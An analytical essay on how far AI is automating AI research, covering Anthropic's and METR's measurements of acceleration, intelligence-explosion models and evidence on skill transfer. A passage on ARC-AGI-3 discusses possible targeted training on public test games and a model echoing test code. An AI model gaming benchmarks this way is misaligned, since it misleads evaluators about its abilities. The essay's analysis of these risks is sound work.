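Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to cover research work as a whole. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

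To get these numbers, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal records and chat messages. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude therefore graded its own contribution, which is a reason for caution about the exact share.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks more sudden than the gradual automation that Paleka predicted for researchers, but some of the abruptness may come from the rating scale. If Claude's share of a task grows steadily from 45% to 55%, and raters say it leads once it does more than half, the task suddenly changes category. Many tasks could have been just below half in February. The scale also makes it risky to extend the trend to full automation by the end of 2027, as the writer Benjamin Todd does in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. The share of work at the top level is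 still zero, so that level has no trend to extend.

### Choosing experiments

Once AI can write the code for any experiment, researchers still have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding, using eight problems of the kind AI developers work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same for every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

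The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This roughly means that it needed less than half the computing time to get an equally good result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Progress on this test looks abrupt or gradual depending on the measure. Models' efficiency, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, had been doubling every 14 months but has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

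The problems were also tidier than real research. Models could get a reliable score for each attempt, usually within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the experts could see their scores. The best experts started by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, so they could ignore improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

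None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. The test is too short and too well defined to show whether models are less original than people.

In a test closer to everyday research, Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step from the work up to that point. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A model with this record is useful to a researcher who is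 stuck, but if it made every decision, it would often replace a good choice with a worse one.

### Running a research programme

Running a research programme means deciding which problems deserve months of work, which results to trust and when to give up. Neither TasteVal nor the test of next steps measures this, because a person had already chosen the problem in both.

The closest thing to a counterexample is a project that Anthropic gave to a group of Claude agents in April 2026, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But their method did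 not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had still chosen the question and written the scoring rules.

Paleka explains that this part is hard to train because researchers often learn whether an idea was good only long after they had it, and each idea yields just one result. A company therefore has very few results to reward in training. Many senior jobs outside AI have the same problem, including business strategy, which is Toner's example of work that is hard to check.

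Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but doubts that this will delay the automation of AI research for long. Breakthrough ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that. If people only had to set the direction, which is a few percent of the work, each of them could direct far more research. Anthropic also suggests that models may learn judgement, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny.

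AI research could therefore be the first occupation in which AI does most of the work, without being the first in which it does all of it. Step 1 already looks sound in the weaker sense, that AI does most of the work in research first. Claude plays a substantial part in over 90% of the research work at Anthropic, and few other employers could report anything similar. The stronger sense, in which AI replaces researchers before it replaces most other workers, depends on whether judgement about goals is harder for AI to acquire than whatever is holding it back in other jobs. A payroll clerk, for example, never has to decide how to use a thousand chips for the next three months. If AI learns that kind of judgement last, Epoch AI will have been right that AI replaces most other workers before researchers, even though AI companies began by automating their own work.

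## How much automated research speeds up AI progress

Even if people still choose the goals, AI that does most of the work could greatly speed up AI research. The pace of progress might rise once, as it might when a company doubles its staff. Or it might keep rising, even without more people or chips, because each improvement helps produce the next one sooner. Only the second case would produce what Good called an intelligence explosion, and whether it happens depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

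### Research that supplies its own researchers

In this debate, *software* means everything in an AI system except the chips, including its design, its training methods and its data. The level of software, *S*, measures how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power. When *S* doubles, half the computing power is enough for the same performance. A simple model relates the growth of *S* to the amount of research labour, *L*:

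growth rate of S = c × Lᵃ / Sᵇ.

Here *c* is a constant, *a* measures how much extra research labour helps, and *b* measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, doubling *S* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b), and progress accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*.

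Suppose *b* is 1. Each doubling of *S* then takes 87% as long as the one before (2^−0.2) if *a* is 1.2, and 123% as long if *a* is 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which multiply *S* by about a thousand, would take five years at a steady pace, just under three years if *a* is 1.2, and fifteen years if *a* is 0.7. With *a* at 1.2, the equation makes *S* infinite after just under four years, so it must stop applying before then.

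Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that human researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI software roughly every six months. This figure is a compromise between two estimates. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, but that leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running a model of given quality had been halving about every four months, but that includes cheaper hardware.

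### What past progress implies

Nobody can observe *a* and *b* directly, but past growth gives their ratio. If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, *a* times the growth rate of effort must equal *b* times the growth rate of software, since otherwise software growth would speed up or slow down. So *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

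Forethought compared growth in software with growth in research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, and concluded that software had probably grown faster. That puts the ratio of software growth to effort growth above 1, which is enough for progress to accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and warns that the data are limited. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a ratio of 1, exactly at the threshold for acceleration, because they take both software and research effort to have tripled each year.

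Much of the disagreement is about how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year. The range is wide partly because some estimates cover the whole process of building a model and others cover only the main training run. If effort tripled each year, the ratio would be 2.1 with tenfold software growth and 0.37 with 1.5-fold growth.

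The ratio also doesn't determine how much progress accelerates. An *a* of 0.3 and a *b* of 0.25 give the same ratio as 1.2 and 1, but with the smaller values each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 87%, and ten doublings take more than four years instead of just under three. If the ratio is above 1, progress should accelerate after full automation, other things being equal, but the acceleration could still be small.

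### The loop before full automation

AI companies still employ researchers, so Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists also derive a condition that applies while people and AI work together. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results on many benchmarks. Tripling *S* adds about seven points to a model's score. In the past, companies had to triple their research effort each year to achieve that. If seven extra points made AI useful enough to triple research effort by itself, the next tripling of *S* would need no more people or chips. To meet this condition, each point would have to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

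To see whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model did not speed up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that is right, productivity rose by only 9% per point, too little for the loop to have been sustaining itself over the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also note that research needs computing power as well as labour, so research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity.

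This result is less reassuring than it seems because it depends heavily on the estimates used. If software growth is tenfold rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and AI's contribution of 9% would exceed it. If the productivity gain is twofold rather than fourfold, AI's contribution falls to about 4% per point, well below either threshold. The gain per point is probably also rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

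### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test promising ideas, often by training a model. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. Without spare chips, even a million automated researchers could do little more than discuss which experiment to run next.

How much this matters depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. With this formula, ten times as much labour on the same chips makes progress 3.5 times as fast, so extra labour still helps without more chips, but much less than it would with them. If experiments are a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense, extra labour soon becomes useless.

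In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research computing and labour at AI companies, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In their baseline model the two replaced each other easily, which would allow a software explosion on existing chips. When they accounted for experiments on the largest models becoming more expensive, the estimate dropped to about zero, which would mean that more labour achieves little unless computing grows with it. Their data were too limited to determine which model is right.

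Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size, so effective computing grows along with labour. This argument holds as long as small experiments remain informative. If a method's value shows only in the largest models, researchers have to keep enlarging their experiments, and better software only keeps the number of experiments from falling.

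There is some evidence that size does matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that past improvements in AI software helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version, AI capability equals

min(S, T) × T,

where *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* stays fixed, raising *S* above *T* achieves nothing, and capability stops at *T*². An automated research department could then invent methods far ahead of its hardware and have to wait for the chips that make them useful. The real relationship is surely less severe, and the researchers note that there are other possible explanations for the pattern.

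AI may also accelerate only some parts of the research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the other half would remain, so efficiency would at most double (Amdahl's law again). Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs a chip at half its theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly finds the improvements it is good at finding and then stalls.

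Whether a spurt stalls depends on whether AI is becoming more efficient or more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. In the paper's model, better software gets more AI research out of each chip and, separately, shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of an AI that lacks judgement doesn't add judgement, so a company could have an enormous AI workforce and still have to wait for a few people. The paper's model leaves out limits on computing, so in practice a company would need both better judgement and enough chips.

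### Delays and losses

Improvements also take time to produce better AI researchers. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Better chip designs take many months to reach data centres, because factories have to adopt them and then produce a stock of chips, and new factories take years to build. A feedback loop in software should therefore start before one in hardware. Forethought reports estimates, which it calls very speculative, that fully automating software research would at first make progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

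Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how such delays limit the loop. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is how many people each patient infects. An improvement in AI makes research more productive, some of that benefit survives testing and reaches the next model, and meanwhile research has become harder. The reproduction number is

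R = (share that survives × gain in productivity) / increase in difficulty.

If *R* is above 1, a small improvement leads to a bigger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. However many AI researchers a company has, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* per cycle. With *R* at 1.5, the effect grows about fivefold in a year if each cycle takes three months, and slightly more than doubles if each takes six.

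Whether progress amplifies itself can depend on how much of AI's useful work reaches the next model. Suppose *R* would be 1.4 if all of it did. If 40% of the benefit is lost because nobody has time to check the results, or because an idea works alone but not in combination with others, *R* falls to 0.84. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a related case for what he calls *lossy self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI but too much is lost along the way for progress to run out of control. METR notes that he reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

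A company can reduce these losses by getting better at checking AI's work, even if people still do the checking. Burtsev also shows that companies could amplify one another's progress even if none has a reproduction number (*R*) above 1 on its own, because a discovery at one company makes researchers at another more productive. *R* can fall below 1 again as a line of research runs out.

Fast progress alone does not show whether *R* is above 1. A company can make fast progress because it has plenty of money and chips, and a loop that has only just become self-amplifying looks like ordinary good progress at first.

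### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best measurement so far of how AI has affected the pace of AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

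METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

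When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule this out.

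METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this estimate. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although some researchers saw early signs of this. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

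Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate *a* and *b*. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even publishing it might not have settled the question.

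The assessment also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the ones AI learns fastest. Anthropic might have doubled its progress on programming and mathematics while its progress on planning or negotiation stayed the same. The best models also already get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

Anthropic's view was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's best estimate was slightly under two, and the company acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it matters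 to Anthropic because its safety policy uses a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

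Cotra notes that AI improves through both better software and more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes 50 units of progress a year. If total progress doubles to 200 units while compute still contributes 50, software must contribute 150, three times as much as before. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

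Next, she assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally to software progress. If computing grows as it would have anyway, progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling software progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

Her last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After several months at two or three times the old pace, researchers have already used up improvements they would otherwise have found later. Keeping up the faster pace therefore takes more labour, and she arrives at about ten times the original amount. She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work.

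The steps are reasonable, but they magnify any error in the starting figure. If software and compute contribute equally, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies that researchers have 2.6 times the labour, and its high figure of 3 implies 25 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Tenfold is a fair central guess, but the range is very wide.

Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a speed-up of about twelvefold, but such reports are weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, wording and vagueness of a similar staff survey, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that Anthropic's survey mostly captured impressions and was not clearly tied to any particular measure of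 productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers elsewhere reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. This surprised even people who follow the subject closely; according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of the speed-up came from chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that is the compute a company uses to train its models. Research compute also includes all the experiments run before training. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they have four times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them four times the compute.

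Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. If both increase by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up (measured in logarithms) and computing for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI's own share would then be 55% of that, or 44%.

The correction would also shrink Cotra's estimate. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers must be 7.4 times as productive to triple software progress without extra research computing, but only three times as productive if computing rises with their productivity.

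Tadepalli infers the growth in research computing from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic may not have been able to get enough chips for that much growth, and it can't use the chips it moves to research to serve customers. If research computing grew by less than researchers' productivity did, AI deserves more of the credit. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on experiments. Those figures would resolve much of this uncertainty, but few are available.

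It is fair to credit AI with the past year's extra computing, since Anthropic would have had less use for it otherwise. But the distinction still matters for the future. Better software can multiply AI researchers within months, while chips arrive only as fast as factories can make them and companies can pay for them. Progress that depends on both therefore cannot accelerate as quickly as progress that depends on software alone.

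### A late arrival instead of a loop

AI may not have caused the change of pace. In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short comments, that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, but it then followed a similar pattern, with the pace suddenly doubling and then staying roughly constant. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training methods a year later.

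This would help explain why the acceleration looks smaller across all developers. OpenAI had already raised the industry's pace before October 2025, so the later figures are compared with a faster baseline. This explanation also fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. But METR thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued, and it had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

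Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several other explanations earlier in the year. He found it plausible that Anthropic had simply built a much larger model than usual, since Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor. A larger model would bring future progress forward without making later progress any faster. METR's finding about training compute now counts against this explanation, at least as an account of the whole year.

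The next year or so should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic adopted a new training method late, its pace of progress should stay near the new level or fall back. If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising even if computing power doesn't grow any faster.

### More research without faster progress

Narayanan instead objects that more research output need not mean faster progress. Economic history gives him some support. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies and governments have had to keep increasing their research effort just to maintain steady growth.

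AI companies' most impressive figures often measure output, such as the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported. Some notes listed in METR's *Notes* suggest how far output and progress can differ. Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive, a substantial gain but far less than eightfold. Another note found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known automated test.

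METR's assessment partly addresses Narayanan's point because it measures how capable the models become rather than how much code or how many papers researchers produce. His point still applies to what the benchmarks don't measure. A research department could find hundreds of small improvements that raise benchmark scores and still not find the new idea that would let a model learn on the job.

Google DeepMind's experience in 2026 also shows that output is a poor guide. AI wrote most of its new code, yet its October safety report found no significant acceleration of its research overall. If good coding agents were enough to double the pace of research, Google should have noticed. The gap between the two companies might mean that Anthropic's internal models were better, its researchers used them more effectively, or it was catching up on something Google already had.

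A month later, Google DeepMind's chief called self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. New models may have changed the situation, and an executive explaining a run of successful releases has reasons to sound more enthusiastic than a safety report. But both statements can be true. Suppose that research effort has to triple every year to keep software improving at a steady rate, and that a company's hiring and new chips raise it by only 50%. AI would then have to double the company's research effort every year just to maintain that rate, so it would be a major factor in every new model without speeding up progress.

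## When skill at AI research would carry over to other fields

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, faster research will matter to teachers and accountants only if the resulting systems also get good at teaching and accounting. Step 3 of the sudden-jump argument is that they will, and its supporters have defended this step less thoroughly than the earlier ones. They have in mind three ways this could happen, which imply very different timing.

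### Three routes

Skill at AI research could carry over directly. An AI that runs a research programme has to plan months ahead, judge which results to trust and learn from its mistakes. If the jobs of trial lawyer and head teacher mostly require the same abilities, the AI that replaces researchers will be able to do those jobs as soon as it exists.

Skill at AI research could also carry over if automated researchers fixed a weakness that limits AI in almost every field, such as its lack of continual learning or its poor *sample efficiency* (it needs far more examples than a person to learn something). Other jobs would change little until the fix arrived, and then a great many would change together. This jump would come some time after AI research was automated, and each copy of the AI would still need some time to learn its job, as a new employee does.

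The last route is training AI one field at a time, which is roughly what Paleka expects for the jobs that companies have neglected. Automated researchers would build practice material for contracts, then tax returns, then lesson plans, much faster than people could. Automation would spread quickly but gradually, so workers in later fields would see other fields automated before their own.

Suppose AI takes over AI research in January 2028 and other office work consists of twenty fields. If its research skill transfers directly, AI masters all twenty that month. If transfer depends on a single fix that works for every field and takes eighteen months to find, AI masters none until the middle of 2029 and then all twenty. If AI has to be trained on each field separately, at one field a month, it masters the last in August 2029. The last two cases finish at nearly the same time, so a forecast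 of the finishing date alone doesn't distinguish a delayed jump from steady progress.

### The case for transfer in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* depends heavily on step 3, since it goes from automated research to superintelligence within months. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind this timeline in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. The last stretch of their forecast goes from an AI that is vastly better than the best people at AI research to one that is vastly better than the best people at every mental task. Part of that gap is breadth, and they judge that gaining it takes about half as much progress as going from the level of the best human researchers to far beyond it, because "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains".

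The forecast doesn't assume that skill at AI research automatically carries over to other fields. Its median guess is that human researchers with no new hardware would need 95 years to close the whole gap. In the forecast this takes about two months, because by then AI makes software progress 250 to 2,000 times as fast as people could alone. The 80% interval runs from four days to more than a century.

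That speed-up applies only to work that research can accelerate. Suppose one of the 95 years is spent waiting for results from outside the company, such as whether a new way of teaching fractions worked. Faster research doesn't shorten that wait, so the total rises from two months to fourteen.

The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the passage on breadth contains several guesses. In the comments, a reader called the step from AI research to other fields under-argued, considering how much depends on it. One of the forecasters agreed, saying they hadn't got around to justifying it thoroughly, and gave two brief reasons for it. The first is that an AI cannot become superhuman at long and varied research projects without general skill at pursuing goals, which should be useful anywhere. The second is that once AI learns from less data than people need, it can pick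 up the knowledge of a new field very quickly. Only the first is an argument that research skill transfers, because the second relies on an improvement that would help in every field but has to be discovered first.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were much less confident about a shorter step, from an AI that is a superb programmer to one that is a superb AI researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the programmer would already be such a researcher, or very nearly. They gave a 55% chance that it would first need new *training environments*, which are sets of practice tasks with a way to score each attempt, and a 30% chance that it would need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from little data. These cases correspond closely to the three routes. If programming skill has only a 15% chance of carrying over freely to AI research, a closely related field, it is hard to see why research skill should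 carry over easily to courtroom work. Presumably they would answer that the later system is far more capable and has already learned to manage long projects.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion. In the same comments, he says that an AI better than people at all of AI research will probably have to compete with the best experts at basically everything except vision. He therefore expects most fields to be fully automated at around the same time, leaving aside vision and physical tasks. If he is right, step 3 is easy, but only because step 1 is much harder. The same is true under Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

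Lifland has since become less sure of the speed. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), he gave a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten. He also said that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly models gain *research taste*, the ability to choose and interpret experiments, as they become generally more capable. TasteVal has since begun to address this, but it measures taste only within AI research.

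### Integrated skills and attached tools

Whether a skill transfers may depend on how it is connected to the rest of the model. Greenblatt illustrates two extremes with the example of an AI that is superhuman at writing kernels, small programs that must run very fast on AI chips.

At one extreme, a model's skill at writing kernels works like a narrow tool attached to the model. The model can use it fluently, but the skill can't draw deeply on the model's other knowledge and adds little to its other abilities. An engineer could move the skill into a small separate model and lose almost nothing. At the other extreme, the skill is integrated with the rest of the model. It depends on good reasoning, extensive knowledge of chips and strategies that also work on other problems, and with a little practice the model could apply most of this in a very different field. An engineer who tried to extract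 the skill would end up with either a bad kernel writer or a generally capable model.

In 2025 Greenblatt thought that models were much closer to the attached tool, especially in the skills that companies had trained hardest. He expected integration to improve as models did, and to be well advanced by the time AI could do virtually all mental work. But AI may take over most AI research before then, while its research skills are still mostly attached. If so, direct transfer to other fields would fail at the stage when the sudden-jump argument depends on it.

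Programming can be widely useful even as an attached tool. For example, a model that plays chess badly can write a chess program that plays well. A superb programmer can build a dedicated tool for any task that a program can do. This includes much of scheduling and data analysis, but very little of the work of calming an angry client.

Outsiders can't easily tell which extreme a model is closer to. OpenAI's o3 was good at working out where a photograph was taken. It could have been applying general reasoning to a task it was never taught, or OpenAI could have trained it on that task, which would have been easy because many photographs on the internet carry location data. On one test, OpenAI models without o3's training in reasoning did almost as well, so the ability may have come mainly from the pictures and text that all these models learn from.

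### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

A cleaner test of transfer is to train a model in one field and measure its performance in others. Researchers often choose mathematics for the training because its answers are easy to check. They also reason by analogy with people. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites neuroscience research as evidence that learning to solve mathematical problems improves people's general reasoning.

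*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment on a small model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics problems. One version learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, and another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer.

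| Test (% correct) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The version trained with reinforcement learning gained 11 points in programming without being trained on it, which is transfer in the strict sense. The version trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Both versions made a very large gain in planning, but this probably overstates how much their planning improved. Since they differed sharply on other tests, the original model may simply have failed to answer the planning questions in the required form.

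*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from a similar experiment. Reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with other mathematics tests, but performance in programming and science stayed flat for models of every size, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle as training went on. Programming is about as close to mathematics as any field of work, so if transfer between those two is this unreliable, transfer from AI research to teaching can't be counted on.

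These experiments do not refute the case in *AI 2027*. The models were small even by 2025 standards, and larger ones may integrate their skills better. The tests also used short questions, while Kokotajlo and Lifland base their argument mainly on the ability to complete long projects. Testing whether that ability carries over would mean training a model only on long research projects and then giving it, say, a month of an accountant's work.

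### Learning an unfamiliar game

Evidence for a shared fix would instead be a model that learned new tasks quickly, with little or no training on anything like them. The ARC Prize Foundation designed a test of roughly this ability and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve every game, usually within a few minutes. An AI's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with people playing for the first time.

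The best AI systems scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. By July, the best verified score on a set of unpublished games had risen to 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on that setup by November, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

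Some progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from changes in how people ran the models. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 retain its reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. With this setup, unmodified versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99% on the published games, so programming skill was useful in a new field. But a better setup can't explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much better than earlier models on the standard one.

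Targeted training might explain it. The foundation's paper describes how a company could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, deliberately or not. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation therefore argues that hidden tasks should differ in kind from public ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that newer models may have been trained on the public games, so results on those games deserve less trust.

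An entry in the foundation's competition suggests that secret training at a large company is not the whole explanation. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an openly available model on a single chip for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agents tested guesses about each game a few moves at a time and recorded confirmed rules and failed guesses in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, though the system used some reinforcement learning. He credits many complementary choices rather than a single breakthrough, which is not what one would expect if a shared fix were responsible.

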